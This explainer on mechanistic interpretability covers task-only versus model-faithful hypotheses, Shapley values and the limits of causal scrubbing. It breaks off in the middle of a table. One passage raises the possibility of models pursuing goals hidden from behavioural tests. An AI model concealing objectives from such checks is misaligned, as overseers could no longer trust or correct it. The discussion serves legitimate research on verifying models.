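# Explaining the task versus explaining the model in mechanistic interpretability

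## What it means to explain a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program does well on examples. The trained network may translate a letter or label a photograph without its makers knowing what steps it takes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still share no formal account of what a "mechanistic description" is.

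In practice, an explanation is a hypothesis about the network's steps that can be tested and scored. For example, someone might propose that a network trained to add two-digit numbers works column by column and carries the one. Someone who had never examined the network could propose the same hypothesis, because schoolbooks teach addition this way, and it would predict the network's answers well as long as the network added correctly. The high score would then come from knowing the task, meaning the input-output function the network learned, and would be little evidence of how the network computes it.

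### Weights and activations

A network is built from small units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. A typical unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. With two incoming numbers x₁ and x₂, a unit might compute

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c).

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are weights. Weights and constants such as c make up the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The result h is an activation, which the network computes afresh for every input. Large language models have billions of weights, and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic describes what researchers see inside one as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Researchers can inspect every number, but none is labeled with what it does.

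Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this design as unusually convenient to take apart. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Apart from some rescaling, the layer simply adds the outputs of the heads and the MLP to the numbers already in the residual stream. A researcher can therefore examine what a single head contributed on a given input, and can replace that contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

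A feature is a variable that a network represents in its activations, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a bracket is still open. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. Often, though, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for a direction, a weighted combination of many activations whose total rises and falls with the variable. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some authors use "feature" to mean something inside the network, such as the direction, while others mean the property of the input that it represents. The difference matters for testing, because a property can be present in the data even if no part of the network represents it.

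### What training leaves open

Training starts from random weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls from the correct one, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. If f(x) is the network's output on input x and y is the correct output, or label, the quantity that training reduces is an average over n examples:

loss = (1/n) × the sum of error(f(x), y).

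This formula depends on the activations only through the output. Two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the examples therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs through different steps. Developers sometimes add terms that favour small weights or sparse activations, which narrows the choice of steps, but they rarely prescribe an algorithm. Barez and colleagues write that we specify how models learn but leave open what they learn. Amodei, quoting his co-founder Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

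Machine-learning researchers called part of this problem underspecification well before the current work on language models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a learning problem as underspecified when the network has more parameters than there are data points, since many settings of the parameters can then fit the data equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) applies the term more specifically to cases where the data don't show which of several predictive features a network should rely on. For example, if photographs of an object nearly always share a background, the object and the background can both predict the label.

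### Two inputs that always agree

The simplest version of the problem has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. The label is *a*, but *a* and *b* are equal in all the data. They are equal because of the data-generating process (whatever produced the inputs and their labels), and the task itself doesn't require *b*. A researcher studies a network trained on these data and hypothesizes that the network reads *a*.

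| Input (*a*, *b*) | In the data? | Label, and output if the network reads *a* | Output if the network reads *b* | Output if it needs both | Output if either will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the data, the hypothesis predicts every output correctly even if the network reads *b*. More inputs with *a* equal to *b*, however many, would only repeat the top two rows of the table. A single input where *a* and *b* differ is enough to tell whether the network reads *a* or *b*. But the table also includes two rules that a researcher could easily overlook, and ruling them out takes both of the lower rows. For example, the input (1, 0) cannot distinguish a network that reads *a* from one that outputs 1 whenever either input is 1.

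A little arithmetic shows how training could produce one network or the other. Suppose the network has one unit that copies *a* and one that copies *b*, and computes its output as

output = w_a × *a* + w_b × *b*,

counting anything above one half as a 1. When *a* and *b* are equal, only the sum of the two weights affects the output, and any pair of weights that sums to 1 gives zero error. Plain training also changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because each weight's correction is proportional to its own input and the inputs are equal. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value. A run that starts from w_a = 0.3 and w_b = 0.1 ends at 0.6 and 0.4, and outputs 1 on the input (1, 0). A run that starts from −0.3 and 0.7 ends at 0 and 1: this network ignores *a* altogether, and outputs 0 on the same input. The data and the procedure were identical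 in both runs, and so was the final loss.

Researchers have deliberately built the same structure into larger experiments. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones; the other also requires proper nesting, meaning that no bracket closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings had equal counts but improper nesting, so they correspond to the input (1, 0); the shortest string of this kind is ")(". The researchers also set up an English version, in which a model turns a statement into a question. "The bird that can sing will leave" should become "Will the bird that can sing leave?", but a model that has learned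 to move the first auxiliary verb to the front will begin with "Can". In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary always gave the correct question.

With images, the conflict is usually between an object and some other cue. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used pictures in which shape and colour, or shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) gives every picture an object class and a texture class, which match with a chosen probability during training. It then tests the classifier on pictures where the two disagree, measuring how often it follows the texture as well as how often it gets the object right, because a wrong answer alone would not show what the classifier had followed.

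These experimenters knew which two rules were competing because they had set up the competition, but a researcher who receives a finished network and its training data has to think of the alternative rule before testing for it.

### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest way to test a hypothesis about a network is to run the network on a set of inputs and count how often its outputs match the hypothesis's predictions. The value of this test depends heavily on the inputs. If *a* equals *b* in every input, the match is perfect but uninformative, while including the input (1, 0) quickly settles the question. For this reason, Williams and colleagues object to treating the study of behaviour as a lesser alternative to looking inside the network. A benchmark score is little evidence of the steps a network takes, but well-chosen edge cases and patterns of failure can favour one algorithm over another.

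Another approach is to look for the hypothesis's variables in the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a variable from activations, often using only a weighted sum of them. If it predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the variable can be recovered from the activations. In the network with weights 0 and 1, a probe would recover *a* perfectly from the unit that copies *a*, although that unit has no effect on the output. On the original data, it would recover *a* just as well from the unit that copies *b*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information that the network uses.

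To get evidence that a network uses the information in an activation, researchers intervene on it. They change the activation while the network is running and see how the output changes. They may set the activation to zero or replace it with its value on a different input. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervene on networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. They run a network on one string, replace the activations of a few units with those from a second, "donor" string, and let the network continue. If those units carry the odd-or-even variable, the final answer should be the correct one for the donor string.

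In the network with weights 0 and 1, the method can reveal which input the output depends on, which output-matching on the original data cannot. If a researcher runs the network on (1, 1) and replaces only the unit that copies *a* with its value on (0, 0), the output stays at 1. If the researcher instead replaces only the unit that copies *b*, the output falls to 0, so the network evidently depends on *b*. Both inputs come from the data, but swapping one unit makes the two units disagree, which never happens in the data. If the researcher swaps both units together, the output also falls to 0, but the mistaken hypothesis that the network reads *a* predicts the same result and so passes the test. An intervention therefore helps decide between rival hypotheses only if they predict different outcomes for that particular swap. Hu and colleagues also caution that an intervention can show that a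 component matters without showing what it computes.

### Why the steps matter

Part of the interest is scientific. Williams and colleagues place the field alongside biology and neuroscience, where a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and what they do, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Such an explanation also suggests where to intervene to get a different result. Barez and colleagues mention that a network trained on a game such as chess or Go may have found methods its developers did not know, which people could learn by working out what the network does.

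A more practical aim is to predict what a network will do with inputs unlike any that people have tried. Li and colleagues compare this with the tolerances that come with an engineered instrument, which tell the user under what conditions it may fail. They treat successful prediction on unseen inputs as a standard of understanding in its own right, whether or not the internal pattern behind the prediction is part of the mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that interpretability aims at explanation, unlike most of machine learning, which aims at prediction. An account of a network can predict correctly without explaining how the network works. For the network with weights 0.6 and 0.4, "The network reads *a*" predicts the output correctly on all four possible inputs, but it is wrong about the steps, since *b* enters the sum every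 time. Interpretability researchers would not call this account faithful, because it does not describe the process that the network really uses.

The last aim is to check a model for objectives that its tests did not reveal. Developers judge a model largely by its behaviour on test inputs, and a model could behave well on all of them while pursuing a goal that shows only in other situations. Barez and colleagues think examining the mechanism is most needed in cases such as detecting intentions hidden from outputs and showing that a model lacks some capability. Behavioural tests can never quite establish that a capability is absent. They also warn that the link from understanding a model to making it safer remains largely untested. In the example of *a* and *b*, a researcher who suspects that the network reads *b* knows to try the input (1, 0). Checking a language model for an unknown objective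 is harder because the researcher does not know which two things have always agreed in the tests, and so has no obvious input to try.

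## Explaining the task and explaining the model: the distinction defined

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The statement that such a network "checks that the brackets are properly nested" could mean three things. It might describe the task, meaning that the network accepts properly nested strings and rejects the others. It might describe the data-generating process, if the dataset's labelling rule (the program that labelled each string) checked for proper nesting. Or it might describe the network's algorithm. For instance, the network might keep a running count along the string, adding one at every opening bracket and subtracting one at every closing bracket, and accept the string only if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

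A researcher would check these claims using different evidence. The labelling rule is in the code that made the dataset, so a researcher could read it without having the network. To check the claim about the task, it is enough to run the network on many strings and look at its answers. To check the claim about the algorithm, the researcher usually has to examine the activations as well.

The sentence can also be true in one sense and false in another. Suppose the labelling rule checked nesting, but the network learned only to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sentence then correctly describes the labelling rule but not the network's algorithm. It also correctly describes what the network accepts among the training strings, where the two rules agree, but it fails on a string such as ")(".

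### Extensional and intensional equivalence

Two procedures are extensionally equivalent on a stated set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. They are intensionally equivalent if they also reach the output by the same intermediate steps. Sorting is the usual example. To sort the list 3, 1, 4, 2, quicksort might pick the 3, then put the smaller numbers (1 and 2) on one side of it and the larger one (4) on the other. It repeats this within each side until the list is sorted. Mergesort cuts the list into halves (3, 1 and 4, 2), sorts each half (1, 3 and 2, 4), and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they would agree on any other list, but only mergesort produces the sorted pair 1, 3 along the way. Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* therefore counts them as two algorithms that perform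 the same function.

Whether two procedures are extensionally equivalent depends on the set of inputs. In the earlier example, the rules "read *a*" and "read *b*" are extensionally equivalent on the data but not on all four possible inputs. The rule "read *a*" and the network with weights 0.6 and 0.4 are extensionally equivalent on all four, but not intensionally equivalent. A hypothesis can therefore match a network's outputs in testing and still be wrong, either because the test inputs were too narrow or because the network reaches the same outputs by different steps. Testing more varied inputs can address the first problem, but if the procedures agree on every input, only evidence from inside the network can distinguish them.

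### Faithful and plausible explanations

In research on explaining language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes a related distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is relying on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

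An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they would be less convinced by an answer that seemed to be based on punctuation. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

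Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-supplied correct answers to test faithfulness, because those answers reflect what the model *should* do. Suppose a network gets 95 out of 100 sums right. The hypothesis that it does schoolbook addition matches all 100 correct answers, but only 95 of the network's outputs. A better hypothesis, which includes the fact that the network drops the carry in certain sums, matches all 100 outputs but only 95 of the correct answers. Scoring against the correct answers would therefore favor the first hypothesis, even though it describes the network less accurately. If the network makes no mistakes, however, both ways of scoring give the same result, and there are no errors to show where the network's method differs from schoolbook addition.

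Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The same steps on the same input do give the same output, so an explanation that implies different outputs from the model's must be wrong somewhere. But the same outputs can also come from different steps, as with quicksort and mergesort. Under this assumption, a method that correctly told a quicksort network from a mergesort network would count as unfaithful, because it would explain two models with the same outputs differently. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption to make it explicit and leave its merits for later discussion. They also argue against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness, because every explanation simplifies and so departs from the model somewhere. The practical question is how faithful an explanation is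 for a given model, task or region of inputs.

Researchers have not settled on how to measure this. They use various indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers also call an explanation "faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the network. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps to match as well. If an explanation implies the values s₁, s₂, … at successive layers, and the network computes the activations x₁, x₂, …, the explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that each sᵢ is close to xᵢ on inputs from a stated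 distribution. A mergesort explanation of a network that runs quicksort would be behaviourally faithful on every list but fail this requirement.

### Marr's levels

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing machine. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps. For a sorting program, "it puts numbers in order" is a computational description, and "it merges sorted halves" is an algorithmic one.

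A neural network's implementation level consists of matrix multiplications and the chips that perform them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know essentially everything about it. Researchers can completely explain any single output by listing every operation the network performed on that input. Such a list amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is far too long to be illuminating. At the computational level, a researcher who chose the task often knows the answer before starting. Most of what remains unknown is at the algorithmic level, which is also where explanatory faithfulness applies.

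The hypothesis that a network adds column by column can be mistaken for a discovery about the network's steps because it is at the algorithmic level, but it comes directly from the way addition is taught in school.

### Task-only hypotheses

A task-only hypothesis is one that someone could have written without examining the network, and that would have scored just as well. This is a working definition of a term that is not established. Whether a hypothesis is task-only depends partly on the test. The column-by-column hypothesis is task-only if the test just compares outputs. Suppose the researcher adds that four particular units in the third layer hold the carry, and tests this by changing those units. Nobody could have picked out those units from knowing arithmetic alone, and the score now depends on what they do. This test is a weaker safeguard against task-only hypotheses if the researcher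 may search very freely for a place where the carry seems to fit.

Hypotheses taken from the task can be wrong. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, so it does not classify photographs only by recognising the objects in them, as the task might suggest. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this mistake. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain.

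A task-only hypothesis can also be true. The hard case for the definition is a network that really does run the textbook algorithm. Imagine two networks that both add two-digit numbers perfectly. To compute 47 + 38, network A adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8 tens. Network B rounds 47 up to 50, adds 38 to get 88, and subtracts the 3 it had added. Both answer 85. The schoolbook hypothesis is true of A and false of B, and it matches the outputs of both perfectly. The effect of that score on a researcher's confidence follows from the rule for updating odds:

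odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the result if the rival is true).

A perfect score is certain in both cases, so the fraction equals 1. A researcher who thought carrying three times as likely as rounding before the test should still think so afterwards. If the network is A, the researcher's hypothesis is true, and there may have been good reasons to favour it from the start, but the score did nothing to support it over the rival.

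To get such evidence, the researcher needs a test on which the two networks differ. For example, the researcher can run the network on 47 + 38 but replace the carry with 0, its value on 42 + 31. If the network carries as hypothesized, the remaining steps give 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 tens, and the answer becomes 75. Network B has no carry to replace. Its intermediate values on 42 + 31 are a total of 81 and a correction of 8. Replacing the total in the original sum with 81 gives 78, and replacing the correction with 8 gives 80. Someone who knew only that the network adds correctly would have no reason to expect 75. If the network gives the predicted wrong answer here and on many other pairs, the researcher has evidence for the schoolbook hypothesis, which could not have come from the perfect score alone.

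Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between "how-possibly" and "how-actually" explanations. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson, 2018) traces the idea to William Dray, who in 1957 described explanations that show how something could have happened when it had seemed impossible. Robert Brandon later argued that the difference lies in the evidence. He held that biologists need five kinds of evidence to explain fully how a trait evolved, including evidence that selection acted on the trait and that it is heritable. With only some of these, they can explain only how the trait might have arisen. Dray, and more recently Patrick Forber, held that some how-possibly explanations are complete because they answer a different question. For Forber, a formal model need only show that an outcome is consistent with certain assumptions.

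Brandon's view fits network A well, since the schoolbook hypothesis stays the same and only the evidence for it grows. Dray's view fits a case where someone doubts that a small transformer could add by carrying at all. A single worked-out design would completely answer that doubt, whatever any trained network does.

### True to the model or true to the data

An earlier dispute in machine learning turned on much the same distinction, in a setting simple enough to work out by hand. It concerned Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. When researchers apply it to a model, the participants are the inputs, and the method divides up the model's output on a particular case. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the expected output when that input becomes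 known. With M inputs,

credit of input i = (1/M!) × the sum over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the output to expect from knowing only the inputs in S.

The dispute was about what v(S) should assume about the inputs not yet revealed. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, use correlations in the data to estimate them from the known inputs. Interventional Shapley values fix the known inputs and let the others vary as if they were unrelated to the known ones.

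Suppose a model computes f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both have a mean of 0. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0 when neither input is known and 1 when x₁ is known, whether or not x₂ is also known. The methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. Under the conditional method, the expected output is then 1, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1 in the data. Whichever input comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. The interventional method sets x₂ to 1 but leaves x₁ at its mean of 0, so the expected output stays at 0. In both orders, x₁ gets a credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

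The same calculation for two other models, on the same data and the same input, shows what each method responds to:

| Model | Conditional credit for x₁ and x₂ | Interventional credit for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| f = x₂ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 |
| f = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ | ½ and ½ | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The conditional credits are identical because x₁ and x₂ carry the same information in the data. The interventional credits follow the model's weights. To calculate them, researchers generally have to evaluate the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 1, and critics have objected to relying on impossible inputs. In the earlier example, though, only an input of this kind could distinguish a network that reads *a* from one that reads *b*.

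Real data show the same pattern. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional ones gave it some, because it correlates with inputs the model used.

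Chen and colleagues nevertheless think that the choice of method depends on the use. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision of the bank's model. In a test on real loan records, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by the attribution each method gave them, then reset the features to the average one by one in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

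A biologist searching for genes that affect a drug response cares less about which of several correlated genes a model happened to use. To study this case, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to pick only a few inputs from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. They still think it is best to be true to the model in most work on explaining AI, where people want to understand the model itself. Mechanistic interpretability is work of this kind.

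The distinction is still in use, for example in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). In another variant, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the credits depend on why the inputs are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ would receive half the credit for f = x₁, because setting x₂ to 1 would also raise x₁. If a third variable causes both, x₂ would receive no credit, even though the model is the same.

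None of these methods shows the steps a network carries out. Even interventional credits depend only on the network's outputs, so a network that uses quicksort and one that uses mergesort would receive the same credits on every list. Credits that are true to the model, in this sense, can show which inputs its output depends on, but not which of the two algorithms it uses.

### Whether a network has a single algorithm

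People who speak of "the network's algorithm" may be assuming too much. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of its examples is the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. People use that name for three procedures that take different steps from 48 and 18 to the answer, 6. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, so 48 divided by 18 leaves 12, 18 divided by 12 leaves 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, and passes through 30, 12 and 6. A third version takes the distance to the nearest multiple, and reaches 6 in one step because 48 is 6 away from 54, a multiple of 18.

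A series of small changes can also turn one algorithm into another. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time in the right place, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if a single stack holds the whole pile, yet making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on one's purpose. Someone programming a small device may care about a difference in memory use that a mathematician would ignore.

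Williams and colleagues make a similar objection about neural networks, rejecting the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. In biology, one account may treat a neuron's firing as a basic event while another explains it through the opening and closing of ion channels, and both are mechanistic. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. In experiments on small networks, several different explanations have passed the same tests, which adds to this concern.

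Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what people want it for, what concepts they already have and how much precision they need. But they maintain that an explanation can be faithful to something definite, which they call the ur-explanation. This is the ideal account of a network's behaviour on a set of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. They adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal structures did not roughly correspond to structure in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations also behave as representations should when researchers intervene on them,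 it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique.

The argument from the network's success gives some reason to expect learned structure inside the network, but not to expect one algorithm over another that works equally well. A quicksort network and a mergesort network would both succeed on new lists, and neither success would be miraculous. (Whether an explanation's success on new inputs can help to choose between algorithms is a separate dispute.) The argument from a researcher's success is stronger because it uses evidence from inside the network, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests in use may be much too weak to support the conclusion. Neither argument shows that only one explanation is correct, since a coarse account and a detailed one could both match the same activations.

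An explanation can be faithful without being the only faithful one, provided that it specifies which intermediate values it is about. Only Euclid's version of his algorithm passes through 30 on the way from 48 and 18 to 6, even if it may be a matter of taste whether his version and the modern one are the same algorithm. People could also disagree about what to call Blass's method with five papers in each stack, but not about whether it sorts those stacks by insertion. With a network, researchers can say which values they expect, in which activations and on which inputs, and then look for them. Several descriptions of network B, in more or less detail, may be faithful, but "it carries the one" would not be among them.

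## Same answers by different steps

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about which values to expect in which activations. It makes every replacement inside the network that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. The method can distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers, but only if the hypothesis is detailed enough, and false hypotheses sometimes pass the test.

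### How causal scrubbing works

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a hypothesis as having three parts. The first is a graph of the network, in which each node is a computation and the arrows show where its result is used. The second is a smaller graph of the algorithm that the network supposedly runs. The third is a correspondence that matches each node of the algorithm to the node of the network that carries it out. The hypothesis implies that any network node without a counterpart in the algorithm is unimportant.

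Suppose a network takes three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C also feeds into D but is unimportant.

This hypothesis allows two kinds of replacement. If two inputs give the same value at a node of the algorithm, the researcher may swap the network's activations at the corresponding node. The researcher may also replace an unimportant activation with one from any input.

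The procedure makes these replacements together, working backwards from the output. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes. D's activation may come from any other input whose answer is yes, say (1, 9, 2). On that input, the first check fails and the second passes. A's activation may therefore come from any input that fails the first check, such as (2, 7, 7), and B's from any that passes the second, such as (0, 4, 8). C's may come from any input, say (6, 1, 1). D now combines activations from three inputs, none of which is the original. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output yes.

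Repeating this many times and averaging the errors gives the scrubbed loss. Redwood Research usually reports it as a percentage:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss).

The shuffled loss is the loss the network would get if its outputs were paired with the labels at random. A hypothesis recovers 100% if the replacements leave the average loss unchanged, and 0% if they raise it to the shuffled loss.

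Many researchers set an activation to zero instead of replacing it with its value on another input. This tests whether the network needs the activation, not whether the activation carries relevant information. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions barely changed it. Their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model apparently relied on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular question.

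Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks the nesting. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it also included claims about what the first two heads read, 84% when it instead included claims about what the third head reads, and 72% when it included both. A more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, which makes the test harder to pass, so a vague hypothesis can easily outscore a precise one that is mostly right.

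It is unclear how good 72% is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, admitted a few months later that he didn't really know what such numbers mean. In a review of the work, he wrote that he thought causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models. The results helped persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability work. Causal scrubbing has remained a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its explanations are not fully faithful by this standard, and tests them by replacing activations with their averages, a test that proved much easier to pass.

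### Hypotheses that are too coarse

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs they had written, so they knew which hypotheses were true. One program took two digits from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and answered yes if 1/x₀ was less than 1/x₁. They tested a hypothesis with a single node, labelled "x₀ is greater than x₁". Its scrubbed loss was 0, the same as for the correct description, while random labels gave 0.49.

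On the input (4, 2), the program compares 0.25 with 0.5 and answers yes. The hypothesis allows the researcher to replace this result only with the result for another pair whose first digit is larger, such as (9, 3), which is also yes. The test replaces nothing inside the node, so any program that answers correctly would pass. The hypothesis correctly describes which function the program computes, and is wrong only if someone takes it to describe the steps. Scheurer and colleagues found this mistake easy to make when a task has an obvious algorithm. The hypothesis is task-only in this test, since anyone who knew the task could have written it.

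Shlegeris replied that causal scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the hypothesis splits the algorithm into several nodes. Suppose a network runs quicksort, using the first number in the list as the dividing point. On the list 3, 1, 4, 2, one part of the network holds the smaller numbers, 1 and 2. A researcher who believes the network runs mergesort claims that this part holds the sorted first half of the list, 1 and 3. If that were true, the researcher could replace the part's activation with its activation on the list 1, 3, 4, 2 without changing the output, because the first halves of both lists contain the same numbers. But the dividing point in the second list is 1, so the part holds no numbers. After the replacement, the network returns only 3, 4. The mergesort hypothesis therefore fails, even though it correctly predicts every output the network gives without replacements.

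Scheurer and colleagues found the same thing with addition. Their program added four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and they tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. All 24 orders give the same total, so comparing ordinary outputs could not have distinguished them. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the one that only exchanges x₀ and x₁, apart from sampling noise. For the other orders, the loss rose with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2. For example, suppose the input is 4, 9, 6, 1 and the hypothesis is that the first step adds x₀ and x₂. The test then allows the result of the first step to be replaced with its result on 5, 0, 5, 3, because x₀ and x₂ add up to 10 in both inputs. But the program's first step adds x₀ and x₁, so the swap replaces 13 with 5, and the total drops from 20 to 12.

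Finer nodes would not reveal the reciprocals, however. Suppose one node in the hypothesis holds x₀, another holds x₁, and a third compares them. The method would allow swaps at the first node only between inputs with the same x₀, and these also have the same 1/x₀. It checks only whether a node treats the same inputs as equivalent, and the correspondence doesn't specify how the node encodes its value. To find out that the program uses reciprocals, a researcher would have to look at the numbers themselves.

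The data can cause a more troublesome version of this problem. Li and colleagues trained their bracket networks on strings that were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Suppose a researcher finds a node that checks whether the numbers are equal and labels it "properly nested". In those strings, equal numbers always coincide with proper nesting, so every swap the label permits leaves the node's value unchanged. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset. Scheurer and colleagues argue that an interpretation can reassure us no more than the most malicious implementation consistent with it would.

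The rules also let a researcher rewrite the network's graph as any other graph that gives the same outputs on the data. This is often useful, for instance for splitting an activation into the part a hypothesis explains and a remainder. But the rules would also permit a table that lists the output for every input, which contains none of the network's steps. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft from Redwood Research by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

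### Errors that cancel

Coarse hypotheses at least predict the network's outputs correctly. Scheurer and colleagues also found hypotheses that got the outputs wrong and still passed. One program was supposed to add up a list of numbers whose last entry was always +1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores the last entry, so the researchers could replace that entry with its value from any other list. Four cases are equally likely:

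| Last entry | Replacement | Error before | Error after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
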